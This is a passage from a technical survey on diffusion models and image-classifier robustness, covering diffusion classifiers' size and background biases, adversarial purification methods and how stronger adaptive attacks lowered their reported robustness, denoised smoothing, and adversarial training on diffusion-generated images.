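Diffusion classifiers also have shortcuts. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) introduced ASOB-Bench, which tests for three kinds of bias. They compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder, so differences in prompt encoding cannot explain the results.

In the attribute tests, the model is shown two objects and must identify which one has a given property. With natural fruit colours, the diffusion classifier assigned the other object's colour to the fruit in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for OpenCLIP. Fathi and colleagues state that the diffusion classifier also matched attributes to the correct object more often than OpenCLIP in every category, but in their results for material and texture it was correct in 7.9 per cent of cases, compared with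 25.9 per cent for OpenCLIP.

In the size-order tests, each image contains one large object and several smaller ones, and the wrong caption changes one object. The diffusion classifier was right 95 per cent of the time when the wrong caption changed the large object and 59 per cent when it changed a small one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 77 per cent. Word order also differed between the two conditions, but maps of the denoising error suggested that size was the main cause. The classifier adds up squared errors over the whole picture, so small errors across a large object can outweigh a large error on a small one.

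The same addition gives the background a strong influence. On images from 20 ImageNet classes, replacing the background with one of conflicting colour lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91 to 77 per cent, and a conflicting texture lowered it to 72 per cent. OpenCLIP lost between 5 and 8 points. The drop with conflicting texture suggests that texture can still affect a diffusion classifier that shows a high shape bias on another benchmark. These results also qualify the Waterbirds result, because a diffusion classifier trained to separate two kinds of bird can learn which features are reliable, while Stable Diffusion 2 was not trained for the task.

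Fathi and colleagues found the same tendencies in Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, but they did not vary spatial frequency. Large objects and backgrounds contain more low-frequency power, so a preference for coarse structure could produce similar errors. However, summing squared errors over pixels gives large areas more weight at every frequency. Filtering the error maps into frequency bands before summing would show how much each effect contributes.

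## Tests of denoising images before classifying them

Purification uses the diffusion model only to clean the image and leaves the labelling to an ordinary classifier, whereas a diffusion classifier has to run its denoiser many times for every label. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise to the input up to a chosen step t*, runs the sampler back from that step to a clean image, and passes the result to the classifier. Neither network was trained on attacked images or needs retraining, so one purifier can in principle protect any classifier against any attack.

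According to the low-frequency explanation, the added noise hides the image's fine detail and the sampler generates new detail to replace it, which removes any perturbation in the original detail. If so, purification should work well against high-frequency corruptions and poorly against low-frequency ones.

### The choice of noise level

In DiffPure, t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones, which favours a high t*. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, which favours a low t*. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the danger of too much noise using data clustered around +1 and −1. Noise can move a value so far towards the other cluster that the sampler returns it to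 the wrong side, which in an image would mean a change of class.

Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and t* = 0.15 for attacks of 4/255 on ImageNet. The best t* depended on the attack. It was 0.15 for StAdv, which shifts pixels, and half that for l-infinity attacks. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore sets the noise level for each image using the size of the diffusion model's score.

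With pixel values between 0 and 1, t* = 0.1 corresponds to a noise level of about 0.17, or 43 steps on the 255-step scale. This is over five times the largest change the attacker may make to any single value, so the noise hides the perturbation at individual pixels. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, however, the perturbation can reach an l2 size of 1.74, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the perturbation. A detector built for that pattern could easily find it in the noisy image, just as a denoiser can find an image-wide wave under strong noise. Purification therefore depends on how the denoiser treats the pattern, as well as on the noise.

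In the first tests, DiffPure was more robust than adversarially trained networks. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, it had a robust accuracy of 70.6 per cent under AutoAttack with EOT, compared with 65.2 per cent for the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the figures were 40.9 and 37.9 per cent. Under StAdv attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 55 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a network adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks.

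### How much of a perturbation passes through

For Gaussian data, the effect of purification on a perturbation has an exact formula. Let c be the clean value of one covariance mode with variance λ, and δ the perturbation along it. The purifier receives c + δ, adds noise of standard deviation σ and draws a new clean value from those that are plausible given the noisy one. The average of these draws is

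w · (c + δ + σe), with w = λ/(λ + σ²),

where w is the Wiener factor from the theory of the best denoiser. The perturbation therefore shrinks to wδ. In the example spectrum of 100/f², a purifier with σ = 1 passes 99 per cent of a perturbation at 1 cycle per image and 3.8 per cent of one at 50 cycles.

This is an illustration, since photographs are not Gaussian. It predicts that purification removes pixel noise but leaves fog in place, and that an attacker who accounts for the purifier will shift to low frequencies. The same factor applies to the image's own content, so at 50 cycles the purifier discards 96 per cent of the real detail in the cat's fur along with the perturbation, and generates new detail in its place.

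*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested DiffPure on ImageNet at three settings, against PGD attacks of size 4/255 on a ResNet-50. The table adds the noise level for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the share of a perturbation that would pass in the Gaussian example.

| t* | Noise level σ | Passed at 10 cycles | Passed at 50 cycles | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
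|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 89% | 24% | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 72% | 10% | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 49% | 4% | 61.7% | 41.7% |

Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 more than halves what the purifier lets through at 50 cycles and lowers clean accuracy by only one point. At 0.4, the purifier also loses half of the waves at 10 cycles, and clean accuracy drops by another 11 points. These results fit the frequency explanation, but more noise also makes the purifier more random, which by itself can make an attack fail. Three settings under one attack are therefore not enough to determine the cause of the peak at 0.3.

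### Repairing noise and fog

Common corruptions are a cleaner test of the prediction, because no attacker adapts to the purifier. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA) for corrupted images. DDA starts like DiffPure, then steers the sampler at every step so that a low-pass version of its estimate stays close to a low-pass version of the input. The filter shrinks the image by a factor of four and enlarges it again, so in a 256-pixel image it keeps frequencies up to about 32 cycles per image. DDA then classifies both the input and the purified image and averages their class probabilities.

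The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over its 15 corruptions.

| Classifier | No purification | DiffPure | DDA without averaging | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 49.4 |

DiffPure lowers the accuracy of every classifier. Steering the sampler recovers most of the loss, but the strongest classifier in the table is still less accurate on the purified images alone than on the corrupted ones. Much of DDA's advantage with that classifier comes from also using its prediction on the unpurified image.

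The results for individual corruptions follow the prediction. Gao and colleagues found that DDA cleans up Gaussian noise, impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG damage, but fails on fog, frost and changes of brightness. Relying on the purified image alone sharply reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast. The Gaussian calculation suggests that this may be because fog lowers the contrast of everything behind it, so the same amount of added noise hides more of the real picture. Nie and colleagues had already listed colour-related corruptions as a weakness of DiffPure, which also fits the prediction, since a colour cast is damage at very low frequencies.

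DDA copies the input's low frequencies by design, and the fog comes with them, so the failures are not independent evidence. Gao and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The diffusion model's training data may include foggy or unusually bright pictures, so the model treats them as natural. A model that had never seen fog might remove some of it, even if the Wiener factor implies otherwise.

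Their tests of the filter come closer to intervening on frequency. With a ResNet-50, shrinking the image by a factor of eight instead of four, which preserves only the input's frequencies up to about 16 cycles, lowered accuracy on shot noise from 48.7 to 40.4 per cent but raised it on glass blur from 12.0 to 19.7 per cent. Pixel noise leaves the frequencies between 16 and 32 cycles fairly usable, so copying them from the input helps. Severe blur damages them, and it is better to let the diffusion model fill them in.

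### How the reported robustness fell

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient of the whole defence, including every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores each step's intermediate results, and with dozens of steps or more the computer runs out of memory. Early evaluations therefore used substitutes. One, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the sampler's and needs little memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

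Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the attack's gradients by backpropagating through a shorter version of the purifier instead of using the adjoint method. The shorter version removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so backpropagation fits in memory. The full defence then classifies the attacked image. They used 200 PGD steps and averaged 20 gradients per step. The table gives the accuracy of the same defence on CIFAR-10 under four attacks of size 8/255.

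| Attack on DiffPure | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Purifier treated as having no effect | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Backpropagation through the short version | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | Backpropagation through the short version | 46.8% |

The accuracy of another purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.6 per cent under BPDA to 24.1 per cent. *ADBM* (2024) confirmed the result for DiffPure with a different method. It computed the full gradient of the real purifier by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and found an accuracy of 45.8 per cent. Adversarially trained networks of the same architecture score 65 to 66 per cent under PGD, so DiffPure's original lead on CIFAR-10 came from a weak attack.

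The fall was much smaller for l2 attacks of size 0.5, where Lee and Kim measured 81.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.5 per cent under their own attack. DiffPure uses a lower t* of 0.075 for these attacks, and the perturbation is about four times as large as the noise along its direction, compared with up to ten times for l-infinity attacks. Purification may therefore protect against small perturbations but not against the larger ones the l-infinity limit permits.

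Nie and colleagues had also found that purification makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Lee and Kim found that it makes them less robust, with the robust accuracy of one such classifier falling from 69.0 to 58.2 per cent when they placed a purifier in front of it. Nie and colleagues had reported 70.6 per cent for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and only 39.9 per cent for one that does not. In Lee and Kim's tests, the figures were 44.8 and 37.2 per cent at t* = 0.1, and 50.4 and 51.3 per cent at t* = 0.2. The random sampler had apparently done better in the earlier tests mostly because its randomness hindered the attack.

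Frequency filtering would give the random sampler some advantage, because in the Gaussian solution it passes a share w of a perturbation, while the sampler without fresh noise passes √w. In the example at σ = 1, the random sampler passes 3.8 per cent at 50 cycles and the other passes 20 per cent. But the sampler without fresh noise also keeps more of the image's own detail, so the formula does not determine which sampler should lead to more accurate classification.

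Lee and Kim proposed a stronger defence that purifies each image eight times, using little noise at first and more later. Its accuracy under attack was 55.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 49.7 per cent on SVHN, both about ten points below adversarial training. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, its accuracy was 42.2 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for adversarial training, but the attack used only 20 steps.

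Papers proposing defences have since tended to report results under both kinds of attack. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) finds that adversarial training is more robust than purification under PGD with EOT, but less robust under AutoAttack. It also notes that the lowest score is usually the one that counts, and by that measure adversarial training still leads on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026) reports 88.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, almost twice DiffPure's re-evaluated score, but the attack it uses takes 20 steps and approximates the gradient through the purifier in a single step. Lee and Kim's attack takes ten times as many steps and uses a more accurate gradient, so the two scores do not establish that TARO is almost twice as robust as DiffPure.

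*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA in particular is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. JPEG compression and simple blurring barely change a clean image, so BPDA can get a useful gradient by treating them as having no effect. This approximation is inaccurate for a diffusion purifier, which makes substantial, structured changes even to clean images, so a high score under BPDA is very weak evidence that the purifier is robust.

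### Protecting low frequencies during purification

Pei and colleagues designed FreqPure around the idea that adversarial perturbations do most of their damage at high frequencies. They compared clean and attacked images and found that the differences in amplitude (the strength of each wave) and phase (its position) grew with frequency. They argue that ordinary purification disturbs all frequencies, so it needlessly harms the intact ones.

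At each step of the reverse process, FreqPure takes the Fourier transform of the denoiser's estimate and replaces the amplitudes below a cutoff with those of the attacked input. Perturbations disturb phases at all frequencies, so FreqPure only requires each phase below a second cutoff to stay within a fixed amount δ of the input's. It then transforms the result back into pixels and adds noise for the next step. The high frequencies come entirely from the diffusion model.

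The phase differences that Pei and colleagues measured grow with frequency, but this may reflect the steep spectrum of photographs as much as any preference of the attack. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had about equal power at all frequencies. Even such a perturbation would produce this pattern, because high-frequency waves in photographs are weaker and so easier to shift. Pei and colleagues' claim that purification excessively damages low frequencies is also doubtful. By their own formula, a wave's phase is disturbed less when its signal-to-noise ratio is higher, and that ratio is highest at low frequencies.

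On CIFAR-10, Pei and colleagues attacked 512 images with 200 PGD steps, averaging 20 gradients per step and using Lee and Kim's short version of the purifier. FreqPure's clean accuracy was 92.2 per cent. Its robust accuracy was 59.4 per cent, 3.6 points above Lee and Kim's defence but still below adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 77.4 per cent. On ImageNet, with 20 PGD steps of at most 4/255, its robust accuracy was 59.8 per cent, compared with 46.6 for Lee and Kim's defence and 39.1 for adversarial training. Pei and colleagues list DiffPure at 56.8 per cent under PGD on CIFAR-10, ten points above the figure Lee and Kim reported. This looks like a copying error, because the clean and AutoAttack scores in the same row are identical to Lee and Kim's.

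They also removed the two components one at a time, with AutoAttack as the test.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 91.8% | 71.7% |
| Amplitude exchange only | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Phase limit only | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Both | 92.2% | 77.4% |

Clean accuracy rises by only 0.4 points, or two images out of 512. If ordinary purification had badly damaged the low frequencies, protecting them should have helped clean images more. Robust accuracy rises by 5.7 points, but that test used the attack that Lee and Kim found to be weaker against purifiers. An ablation under PGD with EOT would be more informative.

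Like FreqPure, GDMP pulls the purified image towards the input, but it does so at all frequencies. Lee and Kim found that this pull made almost no difference to robust accuracy under BPDA. Under their own attack, robust accuracy was 38.4 per cent without the pull, 24.1 per cent when GDMP measured similarity by squared pixel differences, and 6.9 per cent when it used a measure of structural similarity. Pulling the purified image towards an attacked input preserves the perturbation. FreqPure's better results suggest that a pull restricted to low frequencies does less harm, but any perturbation below the cutoff can still pass directly to the classifier. Pei and colleagues did not report attacks confined to those frequencies, and they acknowledge that computing accurate gradients for purifiers remains difficult.

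### Adapting the noise to the image

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, kept FreqPure's reverse process and changed the noise that comes before it. MANI-Pure divides the input's spectrum into bands, eight in the best setting, and calculates the average magnitude M_i of each. It gives band i the weight

1/(M_i^γ + ε_0),

so weak bands, usually the high frequencies, receive large weights. The exponent γ sets how strongly the weights differ, and ε_0 prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the method multiplies white noise by this map before adding it to the image.

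By the published formula, the noise in the last step still has a flat spectrum on average, so it does not target high frequencies, although the method's description suggests that it does. Multiplying independent noise by a fixed map W changes where in the picture the noise is strong, but its expected power is the same at every frequency, namely ΣW(m, n)² over all pixels. EqualSNR does change the noise's spectrum, because it multiplies the noise in the frequency domain.

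MANI-Pure's reported scores are very high, but the attacks used to test it may have been weak. With CLIP as the classifier, it had 94.1 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 91.0 per cent under PGD with EOT and 92.2 per cent under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the figures were 73.1, 67.3 and 68.9 per cent. In the same CIFAR-10 test, plain DiffPure had 85.6 per cent under PGD, only one point below its clean accuracy, whereas Lee and Kim's attack had lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on a different classifier. The MANI-Pure tests used 10 PGD steps instead of 200 and the standard version of AutoAttack instead of the one for randomised defences. Huang and colleagues report that more steps made little difference to the purifiers, but that would also happen if the attack was weak because its gradients carried little information.

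With the WideResNet classifier of the earlier studies, MANI-Pure was 61.3 per cent accurate under PGD, two points above FreqPure. This gain is the more realistic estimate of its benefit. Without FreqPure, the adapted noise raised clean and robust accuracy with CLIP by 0.8 points each, or four images out of 512.

### Attacks on amplitude and phase

Perturbations at known frequencies would test the explanation more directly. Amerehi and Healy (2025) ran a test close to this in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*. They attacked ImageNet classifiers by changing pixels, Fourier amplitudes, Fourier phases or combinations of these, and then purified the images with DiffPure at t* = 0.15. The perturbations for the ResNet-50 were mainly at high frequencies, while those for two networks with transformer layers were at middle to low frequencies. The table gives accuracy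 in per cent, averaged over five kinds of attack.

| Classifier | Frequencies of the perturbations | Attacked | Attacked, then purified | Clean, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | High | 7.5 | 65.6 | 70.1 |
| ViT-B-16 | Middle to low | 0.9 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Swin-B | Middle to low | 0.0 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

After purification, the attack still lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with only 1.2 and 1.5 points for the other two classifiers. If purification worked mainly by filtering out high frequencies, it should have helped the ResNet-50 most. In the Gaussian example, DiffPure at this setting would also pass 94 per cent of a perturbation at 10 cycles, yet the classifiers regained almost all the accuracy they had lost.

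The likely reason is that these perturbations were fragile. The attack's loss penalises the l2 size of the perturbation and appears to include the classifier but not the purifier, so the attack finds small perturbations that only just cross the boundary between two classes. Almost any random change to the image may then undo their effect, even if most of the perturbation remains. Amerehi and Healy conclude that purification handles distortions across the whole spectrum, but their results support this only for attackers who don't know about the purifier. The comparison between classifiers also doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because architecture and perturbation size varied too. A proper test of the prediction would use an attack on the purifier and classifier together, with perturbations confined to one frequency band at a time, as in the experiments of Maiya and colleagues.

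### Randomness or removal of the perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, questioned whether purification removes perturbations. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and measured the l2 distance to the clean originals before and after purifying them. Purification increased the distance from 1.08 to 3.64, or to 2.81 with a sampler that adds no fresh noise. Structural similarity, which is closer to human judgement than l2 distance, fell. The distance also increased on ImageNet and with other attacks.

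This rules out the simple picture in which the purifier carries an attacked image back to its original. It does not rule out removal of the perturbation. In the Gaussian model, the expected squared distance from the clean value along one mode changes from δ² to

2wσ² + w²δ².

The first term comes from the sampler's random choice among plausible images. The second is what remains of the perturbation, which is always smaller than it was before purification. With σ several times as large as the perturbation in each pixel, the first term is larger than the second at most frequencies, so even a perfect purifier would move the image away from the original. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to local changes and finds that they mostly suppress or redirect perturbations and seldom restore the original response.

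To separate the two effects, Yuezhang and Wei fixed the purifier's random numbers. They took small random variations of one image, which lay about 1.00 from their centre, and purified them all with the same noise. This shrank the distance to 0.24. When the noise varied, the distance grew to 3.28. The purifier thus strongly compresses the neighbourhood of an image, but its own randomness adds about 170 times as much variance to the result as the attacker's input does.

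They therefore divide measured robustness into two parts: the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the random numbers, and the accuracy gained when the attacker has to guess them and so attacks in the wrong direction. Averaging over many draws, as EOT does, does not remove the second part, since the best direction for the average may be a poor one for the draw the defence uses. They cite a test by Liu and colleagues in which DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.8 per cent once the attacker knew the random numbers. Results under EOT were about 46 per cent, so nearly two thirds of that remaining robustness would be due to randomness.

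Whether that part counts as robustness depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If the defender keeps the random numbers secret and draws new ones for each image, an attacker with a single attempt faces the higher figure, but one who can submit the same image repeatedly has to succeed only once. The 16.8 per cent figure is the relevant one for the low-frequency explanation, because frequency filtering would still operate if the attacker knew the random numbers. An undefended classifier scores close to zero under such attacks, so the filtering, or some other form of compression, provides a modest gain.

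Yuezhang and Wei found that the strength of the compression predicts this gain across purifiers. They attribute the compression to the denoiser's score, which pulls nearby images together in directions that lead away from natural images and largely preserves changes that lead from one natural image to another. The Gaussian model likewise predicts strong compression of the low-variance modes, which in photographs are mostly fine waves. The two accounts would differ for a low-frequency change that no natural photograph contains. A trained network could detect and compress such a change, even though the Wiener factor would preserve it. Yuezhang and Wei measured compression as a single number for each purifier, without separating the frequencies.

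### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing adds a denoising step to randomised smoothing, the method that gave diffusion classifiers their largest certificates. It denoises each noisy copy of the image before an ordinary classifier labels it, then takes the most common label. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and, according to Yuezhang and Wei, obtained non-trivial certified robustness.

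The formula for the certified l2 radius is the same as before, and it simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p) if the leading label receives a share p of the votes and one other label receives the rest. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as one function and makes no assumption about either. The denoiser helps only by turning noisy copies into pictures that a classifier trained on clean photographs can recognise, so that the correct label receives more votes.

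The certificate does not depend on any attack, so it avoids the dispute over gradients. Its guarantee concerns the vote over all possible noise. The defence estimates that vote from many samples with a stated risk of error, which limits the chance of mistaking a lucky draw for robustness.

As with diffusion classifiers, the guarantee is the same for perturbations of every frequency. White noise has the same strength in every direction, so the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies around the clean and attacked images depends only on ‖δ‖/σ. A certificate would be equally valid for a classifier that relied on fine detail.

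The guarantee covers only small perturbations. With σ = 0.25, certifying an l2 radius of 0.5 requires the correct label to receive about 98 per cent of the votes. Covering every l-infinity attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74, for which the wrong labels must receive fewer than one vote in a hundred billion. More noise lowers the required share of correct votes but makes the images harder to recognise. Denoised smoothing therefore cannot determine how robust purification is against attacks of 8/255, the limit at which the reported accuracy of DiffPure fell from 70.6 to about 46 per cent.

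## Training classifiers on diffusion-generated images

Researchers can use a diffusion model to generate a large set of extra training images, then train an ordinary classifier adversarially with them. Unlike purifiers and diffusion classifiers, the finished classifier doesn't have to run a diffusion model on every image it labels. It is as fast as any other ordinary classifier and adds no randomness, so AutoAttack measures its robustness fairly dependably. This method has produced the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers so far.

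The classifier receives only the diffusion model's finished images, not its intermediate estimates or internal features. The order in which the model generates coarse structure and fine detail can therefore affect the classifier only through traces left in those images, such as errors in fine detail.

### Why adversarial training overfits

An ordinary classifier can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images. But in 2020, Rice and colleagues found that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks, often shortly after a cut in the learning rate, and then falls quickly while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

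In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. Its robust accuracy fell from 54.4 per cent at epoch 91 to 45.3 per cent at the end, when its loss on the training images was close to zero.

Researchers still debate the cause, but many blame a shortage of data. Adversarial training requires a classifier to give the right label for every permitted perturbation of each training image, whereas ordinary training requires it only for the image itself. A large network can learn to do this for 50,000 images without learning a rule that works on new ones, and more images make such memorisation harder.

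### Millions of images from the same 50,000

Wang and colleagues generated the extra images with EDM, trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. The model takes a class as input, so every generated image comes with a label. To obtain one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image.

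Each training batch mixes original and generated images. Originals make up 30 per cent of the batch when there are one million generated images, and 20 per cent when there are more. An epoch still consists of 50,000 images, so adding generated images doesn't make it take longer. Over 400 epochs with one million generated images, each original appears about 120 times instead of 400, and each generated image about 14 times.

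The loss, called TRADES, has two parts:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

CE is the usual classification error on the clean image x with label y. KL measures how much the classifier's output changes when an attack turns x into x′. β controls the balance between accuracy and stability, and is set to 5 for CIFAR-10.

The table compares the results with those of the best earlier classifiers that had the same architecture and used no outside data. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and all figures are percentages.

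| Test | Earlier clean | Earlier robust | New clean | New robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 92.4 | 80.4 | 95.5 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 63.6 | 34.6 | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| SVHN, l-infinity 8/255 | 94.4 | 61.1 | 95.6 | 64.0 |

The earlier classifiers also trained on generated images, from the older type of model that Ho and colleagues introduced. In the last three rows, the earlier classifiers used one million generated images and the new ones used 50 million. When both use one million, the gains in robust accuracy shrink to 0.7 points for l2, 4.1 for CIFAR-100 and 0.8 for SVHN. In the first row, the earlier classifier used more generated images than the new one, 100 million, so the gain there must come from something other than the number of images.

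A network of the same size trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of about 57 per cent on the first test. The best classifier trained with additional real photographs reached 66.6 per cent, four points less than Wang and colleagues achieved without them. This is surprising because the generator was trained only on images the classifier already had. A likely explanation is that the two networks generalise differently. The diffusion model produces plausible images between the training images, which the classifier would not have learned to label correctly on its own. A generator that only copied its training set could not help in this way.

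### More images and longer training

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images for the WideResNet-28-10 while keeping the training at 400 epochs.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
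| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 generated images, and further images add little. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the network's limited capacity, but training length also matters. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, 400 epochs use only 14 million, so most of the 50 million are never used. With 20 million images and larger batches, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised the final robust accuracy from 63.8 to 67.3 per cent. Longer training did not help without generated images.

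Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how network size, number of images and image quality work together. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, almost always using each image once. They varied quality by changing the generator and its number of sampling steps, which gave FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. One of their formulas for the test loss can be written as

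L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants (β here is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The last term remains however large the network and the dataset become. It was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and the formula predicts 0.48 for perfect images.

Following these laws, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples and reached 73.7 per cent robust accuracy and 93.7 per cent clean accuracy. A smaller network, trained with as much computation as Wang and colleagues' best one, had less than a third as many parameters, yet its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher. The laws also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading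 chips of 2024.

Some of the remaining error may come from the test images. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, the three would average 90.5 per cent accuracy over the whole test set. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class clearly, and some clearly showed a different one. Without such images, the network's score rises to 79.5 per cent. With only three labellers, the close match between human accuracy and the predicted limit could be a coincidence. Still, the result is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that attacks on adversarially trained classifiers concentrate at low frequencies, where a change is more likely to alter the visible shape.

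### The current best results

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used the same recipe and 50 million images but replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer. Transformers easily overfit small datasets, and previous attempts to make them robust on CIFAR-10 had lagged behind WideResNets. After 10,000 epochs, their larger model reached 75.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 95.8 per cent on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it reached 44.1 and 82.5 per cent. The transformer needed a different optimiser, but the same change made almost no difference to a WideResNet, so it does not explain the improvement.

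RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, does not list this result. It ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. The same network with an added operation called MeanSparse is second, scoring 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.1 per cent under an attack that approximates the operation's gradient. All of the top ten entries use generated images. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still ranks Wang and colleagues' network first, at 42.7 per cent, and MeanSparse again loses its apparent lead under the stronger attack, falling from 44.8 to 42.3 per cent. The transformer's scores are the highest of these, but they were measured only with AutoAttack. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time, so it omits the purifiers and diffusion classifiers.

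Generated images also help on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues (2026) added four million of them to the adversarial training of two pretrained networks. Under l-infinity attacks of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 49.4 to 54.3 per cent for a convolutional network and from 51.6 to 54.9 per cent for a transformer. Clean accuracy rose by 2.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. Under l2 attacks, which neither network had trained against, the convolutional network's robust accuracy rose by 3.5 points but the transformer's fell by 2.5, so the benefit does not always extend to other attacks.

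Robust classifiers are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, but training on generated images narrows the gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares the classifiers on RobustBench with ordinary ones and reports a clean accuracy of 96.0 per cent for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained the same architecture and reached about 84.6 per cent without generated images and 92.4 per cent with 20 million, which closes about two thirds of the gap.

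### Corruptions and shortcuts

Two other methods use diffusion-generated images to address problems other than adversarial attacks. DiffAug (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2024) adds noise to a training image and then denoises it in one step. This produces a partly synthetic version, which serves as an extra training image.

Of the ways to train a classifier on a diffusion model's output, using images denoised in a single step from a high noise level is the most likely to pass on a bias toward coarse structure. A full sampling run restores fine detail, but a single step leaves the image blurred, so the classifier has less fine detail to learn from.

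If that were the main effect, DiffAug should help most with noise and blur, and might reduce accuracy in fog, as Yin and colleagues found for a low-pass filter. This could be tested by training a second classifier on photographs blurred to the same power spectrum. If DiffAug still did better, the difference would have to come from something else, such as sharp edges, which a trained denoiser can keep but a blur filter cannot.

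In work separate from their experiments on diffusion noise, Scimeca and colleagues train the members of an ensemble to disagree on generated samples, so that they rely on different cues. If every red object in the training set is round, all the members may learn only the colour, because relying on it causes no errors on the training data. A diffusion model can produce unusual combinations, such as a red square, on which a colour classifier and a shape classifier disagree. The method depends on these new combinations, and the cues in them may have similar frequencies. For example, an object's colour and overall outline can both be visible at low frequencies.

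### Quantity, quality and ease

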